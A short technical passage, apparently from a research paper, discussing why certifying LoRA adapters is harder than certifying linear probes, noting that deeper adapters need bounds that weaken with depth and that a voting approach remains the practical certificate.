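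LoRA adapters are much harder to certify because they change the features. If the adapter is on the final layer and its matrix A is fixed, the layer computes Wx + B(Ax), so B is a linear head on the fixed features Ax, and the methods for probes could apply. Deeper adapters would need bounds that pass through many layers of the backbone at every training step. Sosnin and colleagues report that such bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth, and their experiments use small networks. The bounds would also have to handle a language model's cross-entropy loss over tens of thousands of possible tokens. For adapters throughout a language model, the ordinary vote is still the practical certificate.
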